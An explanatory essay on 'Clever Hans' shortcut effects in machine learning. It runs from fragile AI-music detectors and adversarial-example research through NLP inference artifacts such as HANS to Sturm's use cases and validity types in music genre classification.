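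Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, designed their experiment at Deezer to avoid this kind of confound. Many music generators first produce a compressed description of the music, which a decoder then turns into sound. The researchers looked for traces of the decoder. They took 25,000 real tracks, compressed and decoded each with nine settings, and saved the copies at the same bitrate as the originals. Each real track therefore had artificial counterparts with the same composition, performers and genre. They also varied the volume at random during training.

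A fairly simple network told the originals from the copies with 99.8% accuracy, using less than a second of sound at a time. It also correctly identified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator that uses one of the decoders from the training data.

The researchers then altered the test recordings without retraining the network. The table's figures for decoded copies are averages over the nine settings.

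| Alteration | Decoded copies detected (%) | Real tracks recognised as real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Equalisation | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Reverberation | 94.1 | 99.7 |
| Time stretching, up to 20% | 77.8 | 99.4 |
| Re-encoding as MP3 | 48.5 | 99.3 |
| Pitch shifting, up to two semitones | 33.7 | 99.4 |
| White noise | 33.2 | 99.9 |
| Re-encoding as Opus | 30.2 | 99.5 |
| Re-encoding as AAC | 17.3 | 99.7 |

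MP3, Opus and AAC are common compressed formats, so an uploader who saved a track in one of them at a low bitrate could defeat the detector by accident. Results also differed widely between decoders, which the averages don't show. After pitch shifting, the network still detected over 96% of the copies from two types of decoder, but at most about 3% from the other two.

When the detector failed, it nearly always labelled AI-made music as real, whereas an uncertain detector would make mistakes in both directions. This suggests that it detects known traces and classifies everything else as real. When Afchar and colleagues trained it on audio from one type of decoder and tested it on audio from another, it usually detected almost nothing. Further training on the alterations or the new decoder restored the high scores, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation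 or generation method".

### Why pitch shifting hides the traces

In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain that a generator's design determines the traces it leaves in the spectrum. Suppose a decoder leaves faint peaks at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 Hz. Playing the track 10% faster moves them to 5,500, 11,000 and 16,500 Hz, where a detector trained on the original positions will miss them. Time stretching changes the duration but not the pitch, so it should leave the peaks roughly where they were. This may be why time stretching did less harm in the earlier experiment, a result that Afchar and colleagues could not explain.

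The new detector uses a logarithmic frequency scale. If a change of speed multiplies every frequency f by s, then

log(sf) = log s + log f,

so the whole pattern moves by the same distance, log s. The detector slides one learned pattern along the scale and takes the best match. The position of the match also gives an estimate of how much someone changed the speed. Jensen and colleagues had used the same property of logarithms to make their rhythm measure insensitive to tempo. This solves the problem of speed changes by design, but it would not bring back traces that noise or re-encoding had destroyed.

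*MUSEBENCH* (2026) tested a Deezer detector that looks for regularly spaced peaks at high frequencies. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 97.6% in the standard test. The benchmark also includes altered tracks and music that people and AI made together, which substantially affected the detectors' performance.

### Whether a decoder's trace is a fair cue

The traces that generators leave are usually inaudible, like the sound below 20 Hz that helped classifiers label GTZAN. That sound is irrelevant to genre, because genre concerns what people hear. But a detector is supposed to find out how a file was made, and a generator's trace is direct evidence of that. A detector that uses such traces is therefore not a horse, although it is fragile.

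This defence is limited because the artificial examples used by Afchar and colleagues were human performances passed through a decoder. Their network recognises the decoder, not AI composition. If musicians or streaming services began to store ordinary recordings with the same kind of compression, the decoder's trace would become a confound. The detector would also miss an AI-written song that a person had performed and recorded in the usual way. Deezer avoids part of this difficulty by claiming to identify only entirely AI-generated tracks.

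Deezer claims its tool misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, according to Clubic's *Musique générée par IA*. At the volumes reported in June, that would be about 150 missed tracks and fewer than ten wrongly flagged ones a day. Outsiders cannot easily check these rates because Deezer does not reveal exactly how the tool works, according to Popular Science's *This free AI music detector will scan through your playlists*. Judging by the 2025 experiments, altering tracks to avoid detection would mainly increase the number of missed tracks, unless Deezer has already trained its tool on the same alterations.

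## How the comparison reached deep learning and language processing

Psychologists told the story of Clever Hans long before Sturm applied it to music classifiers, so a researcher who compares a neural network with the horse may have got the idea from Sturm, from Pfungst's book or from a psychology lecture. Identifying the source requires further evidence, such as a citation or an acknowledgement.

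### From a conference talk to a workshop

Sturm's colleagues looked for parallels outside music soon after he brought up horses at a conference in October 2014. Thibault Langlois suggested in reply that a horse was what a much-discussed paper in *PLOS Medicine* called a false positive, a research finding that seems true but isn't. The two are less alike than he suggested, because a chance finding usually disappears when someone repeats the experiment, while a classifier that relies on a confound keeps scoring well as long as the confound remains in the data.

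In February 2016, Sturm explained horses at a machine learning meetup in Paris. That June, Igor, who writes the blog Nuit Blanche, posted the abstract of Sturm's ballroom study and mentioned a difficulty peculiar to fields like music. People who train image classifiers often add altered copies of their pictures to the training data, but some similar alterations, such as playing a piece backwards, wreck the music.

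By then, Sturm was organising a workshop at Queen Mary University of London called "On 'Horses' and 'Potemkin Villages' in Applied Machine Learning". The university asked researchers in its notice, *HORSE 2016* (2016), whether they had uncovered a horse in their own domain. In a letter that Igor (2016) published, Sturm wrote that he already had contributions on acoustic surveillance, finance, software for reproducible research and the prediction of Instagram likes.

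The workshop took place on 19 September 2016, with ten speakers and an audience of about 60. According to Sturm's account, which Igor (2016) reproduced in *Sunday Morning Videos*, the audience included artists, government employees and people from industry. Sturm opened with a talk on what horses are and why the metaphor is appropriate. He presented a horse he had uncovered by altering recordings and generating new ones, and ended with advice for researchers who discover that their own system is a horse.

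Mathieu Lagrange and Mathias Rossignol brought a case from the study of urban sound, which Lagrange and colleagues had published in 2015 as *The bag-of-frames approach: a not so sufficient model for urban soundscapes*. A "bag of frames" describes a recording by the overall distribution of its short slices, ignoring their order. Researchers had reported in 2007 that this was enough to recognise urban soundscapes such as streets and parks. When Lagrange and colleagues tried the approach on several other collections, it did much worse. They attributed the original success to the dataset, in which the recordings within each class varied very little.

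GTZAN's repeated artists had a similar effect. Aucouturier and Défréville helped produce both the 2007 result and the study that overturned it. The bag-of-frames method may still have used real differences between the soundscapes that were too crude for classifying more varied recordings, so the case doesn't show that it used anything irrelevant to a street.

The other half of the workshop's title probably came from deep learning. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first released in 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts built to impress visitors. The classifiers did well on ordinary images but failed on unusual ones. Sturm may have taken the phrase from this paper, and Goodfellow soon borrowed Sturm's horse comparison.

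### A library named after the horse

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and others released CleverHans, a free software library for testing how easily adversarial examples mislead a machine-learning system. The "About the name" section of the version 1.0.0 documentation credits a presentation by Sturm, "Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms: Are Your Machine Learnings Learning What You Think?", and his 2014 paper on horses. Version 2.1.0, from 2018, had 25 named authors and kept the same credit.

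This is the best-documented step from music to deep learning because the people who borrowed the name said where they found it. They did not mention the London workshop.

They explained the story as a metaphor for systems that are very accurate on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but "do not actually understand the underlying task" and do badly on other inputs. Sturm's definition depends on the characteristics a system uses. Their explanation also covers how a system performs when the inputs change, and the library measures only that performance.

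One of the attacks in its first tutorials, Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method, shows how this works. Let x be an image, y its correct label and J(x, y) the network's loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the tester then measures accuracy on the altered images.

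As with the attacks on music networks, failing this test doesn't make a network a horse. Conversely, a genre classifier that relied only on loudness might withstand many small changes without detecting anything that makes music disco. The library's name comes from Sturm's work, but its tests cannot replace his.

Later work brought the two ideas closer together, at least for images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each small photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then altered the photograph, in ways people would hardly notice, until a network assigned it to that class. They labelled each altered photograph with its target class and trained a new network only on these photographs. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified about 63% of ordinary test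 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs. An attack can mislead a network by adding patterns that help predict the labels but that people don't notice, much as GTZAN classifiers used sound below 20 Hz. Some adversarial examples may work differently, and the finding isn't directly about music.

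The library's developers also hoped to remove one source of misleading results by giving everyone the same implementations. When a network does well against an attack, either the network is robust or the attack was weak, and the score doesn't show which. They asked users to report the version of the library, the attack and all its settings. The same kind of detail would have made Sturm's early filtering experiments easier to judge, because he did not report how many filters had failed.

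### Heat maps and a source tag

A photograph classifier provided an example that readers can check by eye, and it happened to involve horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems trained to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, which summarise many small patches of an image statistically, much as the older genre systems summarised slices of sound. The two systems were about equally good at recognising horses.

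To see what each had used, the researchers made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to the answer. Their technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the system's score for "horse" and passes it back towards the pixels. In its basic form, each unit divides its share R of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

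Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 3 and 1. The relevance of all the pixels therefore adds up to roughly the original score.

The deep network's heat maps mostly highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector system's heat maps often highlighted a source tag instead, a small line of text at the edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. The system no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and after they pasted it onto a photograph of a sports car, the system labelled the car a horse.

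These two changes make the case convincing, because a heat map only suggests where to look and can be wrong, as the tests of LIME on music showed. Pasting the tag into another picture shows that the tag is enough to produce the answer, and removing it shows that the system needed the tag in pictures that had one. Pfungst made similar changes when he hid from Hans and then deliberately moved his head at the wrong moment.

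Still, the tag can account for only about a fifth of the horse photographs. The system must have recognised the others in other ways, so judging the whole classifier at once would hide its use of several strategies.

Searching thousands of heat maps by eye for those strategies would take too long, and the results would depend on what the viewer expected. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search with a method they called spectral relevance analysis.

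1. Make a heat map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size, so that a program can compare them.
3. Group the maps by similarity.
4. Use the mathematics of the grouping to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at a few images from each group and work out what the highlighted parts have in common.

This revealed four strategies that the Fisher vector system used to recognize horses. One detected a horse and rider, and another detected hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two used the source tag, which appeared in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. A person still has to decide whether each strategy is acceptable. Most people would reject using the tag, but using hurdles is a less clear case, since they do suggest that a horse is nearby.

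The team's institute told the press that the range of strategies had surprised the researchers. insideHPC's *Any better than Clever Hans?* quotes them as saying that even modern systems had not always found an approach meaningful from a human point of view.

Their use of the horse's name doesn't show that they took the comparison from Sturm. The heat-map technique dates from 2015 and grew out of work on images, and anyone could have used the story of the horse. They are at least as likely to have arrived at the comparison independently as to have borrowed it from him, whereas the software library's acknowledgement confirms that its developers did borrow it.

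Later accounts of the comparison's history often leave out music. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Clever Hans as a term from animal psychology that researchers adopted in other fields, including machine learning. It says Hans relied on subtle facial expressions, but Pfungst had traced the effect mainly to movements of the questioner's head. The survey's version seems to come from the story's many retellings.

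Heat maps are harder to use with sound than with images. A viewer can read a line of text in the corner of a photograph, but a bright patch on a spectrogram may contain a snare drum, part of a voice and some tape hiss at once. Even when a method finds the important region, the experimenter may not be able to identify the cue in it. The sound below 20 Hz in GTZAN was unusually easy to identify.

### Clever Hans effects without labels

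In the cases so far, the irrelevant cue was useful because it matched the labels in the training data. Many current systems begin with unsupervised learning, in which a model learns to represent images or sounds without labels, and other people then build classifiers on top of it. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the same kind of fault in these models. Three of them, Samek, Müller and Montavon, had worked on the 2019 study, which this paper directly continues.

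One of their examples was a model of medical images that others might use to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The model's representation of an X-ray depended partly on text printed on the scan. A classifier built on that representation can then base its diagnoses on the text, although the people who trained the original model had no particular disease in mind.

Another example came from anomaly detection, in which a system learns what normal objects look like and flags anything unusual. Some detectors of faulty industrial parts performed well on the benchmark but relied heavily on fine, noisy detail in the photographs. When researchers resized the images with a smoother method, which removed some of that detail but left the faults in place, the detectors missed more faults.

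This makes a horse harder to notice, because the fault is in the representation, while the final classifier's builder may have balanced their own dataset correctly. Dozens of other systems may also use the same representation. The pretrained audio models behind recent emotion classifiers carry the same risk.

### "Shortcut learning"

By 2020, researchers had described so many of these failures under different names that Geirhos and colleagues proposed treating them as one problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as real-world ones. They listed the Clever Hans effect as one of the older names for the problem and retold the tank story, as Sturm had.

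They illustrated the definition with a small experiment. A network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the bottom left or top right, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the shapes swapped positions, it mislabeled both, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

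Geirhos and colleagues grouped the rules a model could learn by which tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training examples and fail on an ordinary test set. Shortcuts also work on a test set collected in the same way as the training data, but only the intended rule still works on data from elsewhere. An ordinary benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, as Sturm had argued about GTZAN.

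The term "shortcut learning" had an advantage over "horse", because anyone can measure whether accuracy falls on a second dataset, whereas deciding whether a characteristic is irrelevant may require musical judgement. But the result depends on which second dataset is chosen. If metal is loud in both datasets, a classifier that recognises it by loudness may remain accurate. Sturm would already call this classifier a horse, but a test of shortcut learning would need a third dataset, with quiet metal, to detect the problem.

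*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats Clever Hans behaviour as equivalent to a shortcut, as the paper defines it, and says that researchers have seldom formalised the behaviour. Sturm had partly done this for music with his formal definition of a use case.

Geirhos and colleagues also adapted Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one explains its behaviour. In their version, nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. The rule is sensible for deciding what to claim, but following it does not prove that the simpler explanation is true.

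### Right answers for the wrong reasons in language

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to handle human language, encountered the problem in a task called inference. A system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and determines whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To do this properly, it has to compare the two sentences.

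In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypothesis. It was right on about 67% of one major dataset and 53% of another, MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording, such as "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. The experiment is like asking a model questions about music without giving it the recording.

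This showed that the datasets contained clues, but not that systems reading both sentences relied on them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested a different suspicion about how such systems compare the sentences. Their test set is called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI (natural language inference) Systems. The acronym spells the horse's name, but this alone doesn't show that they knew of the horse from Sturm's work.

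They suspected that systems used three simple rules. The first is to answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The second is stricter and requires the words to occur consecutively and in the same order. The third requires the hypothesis to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For each rule, the table gives an example where it fails and the numbers of MultiNLI training examples that agree and disagree with it.

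| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis, which does not follow | Training examples that agree | Training examples that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Same words in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Complete unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

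The first rule gives the right answer on about 89% of the training examples to which it applies, and each of the other two on about 95%. The examples to which the rules apply make up less than 1% of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, so a system that never learns the exceptions loses little accuracy in training. It also loses little on an ordinary test set, which has the same proportions.

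McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them, but the suspected rules give the answer "entailment" for every pair. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then among the strongest. BERT was right on about 84% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, all four systems did very well when "entailment" was the correct answer. When it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%.

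Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on HANS as a whole, about the same as guessing. Splitting the score by correct answer distinguishes the two, because a system that guesses is right about half the time whether or not the correct answer is "entailment", while these systems consistently gave the answer that the rules predict.

This is stronger evidence than most of the deflation experiments provided, because the researchers stated the suspected rules in advance and wrote sentences to fit them, rather than searching for sentences that a particular system would get wrong. The templates produce some odd sentences, which might have contributed to the errors, but odd wording alone would not explain why the same systems did so well when the answer was "entailment".

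When McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data, the systems improved greatly on HANS. Like training music classifiers on filtered or pitch-shifted recordings, this removes a known weakness but does not show whether the systems have learned grammar or only the new templates.

A later experiment showed that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how they handle word order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only the random choices made in training. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's ordinary test material. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from zero to 66.2%.

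Systems with almost the same score had therefore learned different rules. Sturm had used an imaginary waltz recogniser to argue that one cannot tell from a score which system has the right ability. This experiment demonstrated the same point with real systems. It also means that a conclusion about one trained copy may not hold for another.

Benjamin Heinzerling made the comparison with the horse explicit in his July 2019 essay *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. He was responding to Niven and Kao's finding that BERT's accuracy on a test of argument comprehension fell from 77% to chance when they balanced the cue words. He connected this finding with other studies, including HANS, and praised Niven and Kao for becoming suspicious of a good result.

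The essay contained no new experiment, but it connected scattered findings in a memorable story. It drew on work about language and on the real horse rather than on the earlier music research. Music researchers had reached their own "moment" about five years before, and the two fields developed the same testing habit mostly independently.

### Irrelevant changes in sound and in text

The experimenter's job is harder in one respect with text, because words cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Turning down a frequency band by one decibel leaves a song essentially as it was, and the experimenter can increase the cut gradually until listeners begin to notice. In text, even a small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "paid" with "was paid by", for example, reverses who got the money.

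Some changes to a text nevertheless leave the correct answer unchanged. Swapping "doctor" for "lawyer" throughout a pair of sentences doesn't change the logical relation between them. Adding a sentence can also be safe if it is irrelevant to the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that systems had to answer questions about. One question asked about a quarterback in a Super Bowl, and the added sentence gave similar information about a different player in an invented championship. The average F-score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

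Adding the sentence is like filtering a recording, because it doesn't change the right answer. Jia and Liang wrote the sentence to look like an answer, so adding it is closer to searching for the worst filter than to adding ordinary noise. People need to check that such changes leave the right answer the same, just as Gouyon and colleagues asked volunteers whether they could still hear the singing in filtered clips. Readers can usually check this more precisely than listeners can, since the meaning of a short sentence is less open to dispute than the mood of a song.

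Most of the music experiments altered the suspected cue but kept the right answer the same, so a system that depends on the cue fails by changing its answer. In HANS, McCoy and colleagues instead kept the cue, the shared words, and varied the right answer, so such a system fails by giving the same answer when it should change it.

The second kind of test is easy in language because rearranging a few words produces a new sentence whose correct label is known. Turning a recording of a Cha Cha into a Tango is harder. The closest musical equivalent is an experiment in which Sturm brought different dances to nearly the same tempo and DeSPerF gave them all the same label.

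A test that keeps the cue and changes the answer also avoids the objection that the material is unnatural. "The doctor paid the actor" is as ordinary as "The actor paid the doctor", whereas a filtered song may contain combinations of features that were absent from the system's training data. Musicians could create a similar test by recording the same piece in two genres, with the same players, studio and tempo. This would cost far more than writing sentences from templates, but any difference between the two versions would have to come from how the musicians played.

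## When a cue counts as irrelevant

Calling a system a horse means calling its cue irrelevant, which requires a standard of relevance. Hardly anyone would defend a genre classifier that relies on sound below 20 Hz, but reasonable people disagree about whether tempo is a relevant cue in ballroom music, or loudness in metal. If musicians recorded the same piece as a Cha Cha and as a Tango, a system that told the two versions apart would have to be using something in the playing, but someone would still have to decide whether that cue was relevant.

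Sturm judged whether a cue is irrelevant by the system's use case, his term for an explicit statement of what a system is for. He argued that without a use case, a high score supports no claim about a system's ability, because nobody has said which ability the test was meant to measure.

### The parts of a use case

Sturm, Bardeli and colleagues (2014), in *Formalizing the Problem of Music Description*, defined four parts. The music universe, written Ω, is the music itself. The recording universe, R, contains the recordings of that music that the system may receive. They kept these apart because one can point to a score of Beethoven's Fifth but not to Beethoven's Fifth. The third part is the set of permitted descriptions, D, which consists of a vocabulary and a rule for combining its words. A system is then a function

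S : R → D,

which gives every recording a permitted description. The fourth part, the success criteria, determines which descriptions are acceptable.

One of their examples uses music by Buckwheat Zydeco, music by Vivaldi and traditional Beijing opera. The system may label each piece "blues" or "classical", or leave it unlabelled. One possible criterion is that it must label the zydeco blues and the Vivaldi classical, and leave the opera unlabelled. Another is that it must always give the first two some label and must label the opera less than 10% of the time. A system that called Vivaldi blues could meet the second criterion but not the first.

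Success criteria can also cover speed or how the system reaches its answer. For example, they may require the system to estimate tempo from how often notes begin. In *Revisiting Priorities*, Sturm (2016) used a criterion of this kind to write two use cases for the BALLROOM dataset. The last row of the table applies these use cases to DeSPerF, the deep network he had tested by stretching recordings.

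| Part | First use case | Second use case |
|---|---|---|
| Music | Dance music that meets the competition rules | The same |
| Recordings | Half-minute excerpts | The same |
| Descriptions | The name of one dance | The same |
| Success criteria | More correct labels than random choice would give | The same, but independent of tempo |
| DeSPerF | Adequate: 91.4%, compared with 14.3% by chance | A horse: tempo changes of at most 6% can reduce it to chance |

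People could use DeSPerF to sort recordings for dance competitions, but not to find Cha Cha rhythms in other music. The ordinary test score is evidence only for the first use, because the test does not control tempo.

Sturm limits the music to pieces that meet the tempo rules, but his example of a Cha Cha slowed to 108 beats per minute, which DeSPerF calls a Quickstep, falls outside them. His conclusion still holds because an average increase of only 3.7 beats per minute was enough to make DeSPerF label Cha Chas as Tangos, and a Cha Cha at 124 would still be within the limits after that increase. But the second use case would make more sense if it covered dance music at any tempo.

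Researchers could also use a use case to excuse almost any cue. If they discover that a system relies on tempo, they can write a use case that allows tempo. Sturm called this the sharpshooter fallacy, after the marksman who shoots first and then paints the target around the holes. A use case guards against this only if researchers write it down before they see the results.

### If the application works

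People who use a music system mostly care about its results. If it sorts their records correctly, they may not mind whether it used rhythm or tape hiss.

Sturm and colleagues accepted a version of this argument. They cited as a model a 1997 study by Dannenberg and colleagues, who wanted a computer accompanist to recognise a musician's playing style, such as "lyrical", "frantic" or "syncopated". Dannenberg's team did not define the styles. The musician only had to produce them at will, and the program had to recognise them reliably from five seconds of playing. Sturm and colleagues conceded that it makes no difference whether such a system bases its decisions on the music, as long as it satisfies the performer.

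Dannenberg's team could check this because they tried the system in a live performance. It did worse there than in the laboratory, but they found that they could reduce false alarms by acting only on the classifier's more confident answers.

Turnbull and colleagues, by contrast, built a tagger that described each song with ten words from a list of 174. They wanted "sensible" annotations but didn't define "sensible". They tested the tagger by comparing its words with existing ones. If a song did not have exactly ten, they added or removed words at random. Agreement with such a list is weak evidence that a user would find the annotations sensible.

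The argument from results therefore succeeds when somebody has tested the application, but such tests seem to be rare in genre recognition. For *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition*, Green, Sturm and colleagues (2024) read 560 publications, nearly all from 2013 to 2022. They found 155 that appealed to imagined uses by industry or listeners, and 103 that justified the work by pointing out that others had done it. Higher scores also may not help users. Sturm and Flexer cite research on music similarity in which statistically significant differences between systems were sometimes too small to matter to users.

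Ilyas and colleagues strengthened the case for predictive cues with a 2019 experiment on altered photographs. They claimed that features people can't see can be truly predictive, so such features aren't necessarily accidents of training.

A cue can be inaudible and still help predict genre. In the GTZAN dataset, sound below 20 Hz predicted genre at more than twice the chance rate for artists the classifier had not been trained on. Perhaps studios that record different genres leave different kinds of rumble. If so, the cue might also work on other collections.

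But a predictive cue can still be unsuitable for a system's purpose. A shop that only wants its files sorted into existing categories could use inaudible rumble, as long as the rumble kept predicting the categories of new stock. Rumble would not help a program find songs that sound alike, or explain to a listener what makes a song disco. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on photographs from the same collection as the training pictures, so a habit of the people who assembled the collection could be as predictive as a real property of cats.

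### Larger and separate collections

In the forum thread that Sturm started in October 2014, Thibault Langlois saw no reason for anyone to be angry with Sturm for pointing out the problem. Langlois had just written the paper on use cases with him, but he blamed the datasets for most of the trouble.

Langlois's example was ISMIR2004, a well-known genre dataset. He thought it would be very hard to train a classifier on it without making a horse, and recommended reserving it for testing systems trained on a much larger collection. He also suggested that nobody might be talking about horses if the dataset had been so large and difficult that the best system's F-score was only 35%.

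The remark about difficulty is unconvincing. A low score would discourage people from making strong claims about a system, but it doesn't show whether the system uses relevant cues. A system can score 35% from hiss as easily as from harmony, and Sturm's hypothetical waltz recogniser scored less than 29% with a perfectly relevant cue.

Testing on a separate collection is a much better proposal. Sturm replied to the general call for more data that even a billion BALLROOM recordings would not change his conclusions if they all followed the competition tempos. In 2023 he and Arthur Flexer checked something close to this in a deliberately ordinary experiment, described in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*. They trained several standard classifiers on 488 BALLROOM recordings, using 13 numbers that describe how the onsets of sounds repeat, and tested them on the other 210. They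 then tested the same classifiers on X-BALLROOM, 3,484 recordings of the same eight dances that other researchers had downloaded from the same website more than ten years later. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | BALLROOM test recordings | X-BALLROOM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 66.2 | 62.2 |
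| Five nearest neighbours | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Random choice | 12 | 12 |

The classifiers all depended on tempo. When Sturm and Flexer stretched or shortened the original test recordings by up to 15%, without changing the pitch, every classifier fell to about the level of random choice. Testing on a new collection five times the size of the old one had not revealed this dependence, because the classifiers lost only a few points there.

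Langlois asked for completely distinct collections, but these two came from one website that sells music to ballroom dancers. Music from ordinary dance halls would have been a harder test. Accuracy often falls when researchers test genre classifiers on a collection from another source, but the reason is unclear. Sturm and Flexer point out that annotators use labels like "rock" differently, so a classifier may fail because the labels mean something different in the new collection rather than because it used a poor cue.

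Following Langlois's advice is therefore a useful check, especially against repeated artists and the quirks of a single archive, but it can't replace an experiment that changes the suspected cue.

### If genre has no definition

Sturm has more difficulty with genre than with ballroom dancing, because genre has no rule book. Sturm and Flexer cite a study in which people sorted songs into 19 genres, and individual accuracy ranged from 26% to 71%. Green and colleagues collected several reasons for such disagreement from the few papers that discussed theories of genre. Genres keep changing, different groups of people understand them differently, and they depend partly on things other than sound, including the social groups that identify with them. On this view, a production style or a record company's marketing may help make a song country, and a critic who calls such a cue irrelevant seems to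 be assuming a definition that nobody has agreed on.

Borderline cues are hard to judge with confidence. Qin and Lerch assumed that the instruments' exact tuning is irrelevant to genre, and few listeners would object. Loudness is less clear, since some people would say that metal has to be loud. For a cue like loudness, a critic needs either a listening test or a stated purpose before calling a system that relies on it a horse.

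That argument does not work against the clearest cases. People who disagree about whether a song is country or rock can still agree that turning down some frequencies has not made it reggae. Many other questions about music, such as whether somebody is singing, have much firmer answers than questions about genre.

The argument also makes high benchmark scores harder to defend. If listeners can't agree on genres, a system that reproduces 90% of one compiler's labels has probably learned something about that compiler's choices. Sturm and Flexer say that it makes no sense for a system to exceed the level at which people agree with one another, and that systems for judging music similarity had already reached that limit by 2009. Anyone who says that genre is undefined to avoid the charge that a classifier is a horse must also give up the claim that it recognises genre.

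A use case can avoid this problem by adopting one person's definition, as Dannenberg's team did with their performer. This depends on that person being consistent. When researchers asked people to judge music similarity on two occasions, people agreed with their own earlier judgments only slightly more than with other people's. Attempts to learn one annotator's way of labelling chords were more successful.

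### Four types of validity

Sturm and Flexer tried to put the dispute in terms that other sciences already use. They took four types of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments, and stressed that only a conclusion can be valid, not an experiment. The same BALLROOM results can support one conclusion but not another.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things vary together or only seem to by chance. The BALLROOM classifiers clearly did better than random choice, but the table doesn't justify concluding that discriminant methods are better than nearest-neighbour methods. When Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data, the best discriminant method beat the best nearest-neighbour method only about three times in five.

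Internal validity concerns causes, in this case why the classifiers scored well. Their scores would show that they recognised the rhythms only if there were no other way to get the labels right. Tempo is another way, and the stretching test showed that the classifiers relied on it.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. BALLROOM has separate labels for Waltz and Viennese Waltz, which differ partly in tempo, so even a perfect score on these labels would not measure rhythm recognition alone.

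External validity is whether a finding holds elsewhere. Whatever the classifiers had learned from BALLROOM carried over to later recordings from the same website. That does not mean they would recognise the same rhythms in other music, since nobody had shown that they recognised rhythm at all.

These distinctions help explain why some popular remedies don't address the problem. Testing on a second collection addresses external validity but may not address internal validity. Statistical tests mostly address whether a result could be due to chance. Sturm calculated that the probability of DeSPerF reaching its BALLROOM score by luck was below 10⁻¹³⁸. This is overwhelming evidence that the system had learned something, but no evidence that what it learned was rhythm.

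Sturm and Flexer concluded that the usual experiment, by itself, supports nothing more general than "the system has learned something about the dataset", although broader conclusions may still be true. Their own analysis shows that one can sometimes rule out an explanation without a new experiment. Their features contain almost no information about timbre, so the classifiers could not have been recognising instruments.

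They also noted that the textbook has equations on only five of its 623 pages. This frustrated them as engineers, but they came to think that formulas for validity would be little use. This is a marked change from 2014, when Sturm hoped to rely largely on formal definitions.

### Invented genres and planned experiments

Sturm and Collins (2014), in *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge*, tried to avoid the argument about definitions by inventing two genres. They borrowed the names from psychology, where "Kiki" is a spiky shape and "Bouba" a rounded one. Kiki alternates accelerating build-ups with chaotic "freak-out" sections, while Bouba is a slow chorale with heavy reverberation. Computer programs define and compose both genres, so every label is correct. The programs can produce about one copyright-free piece a second.

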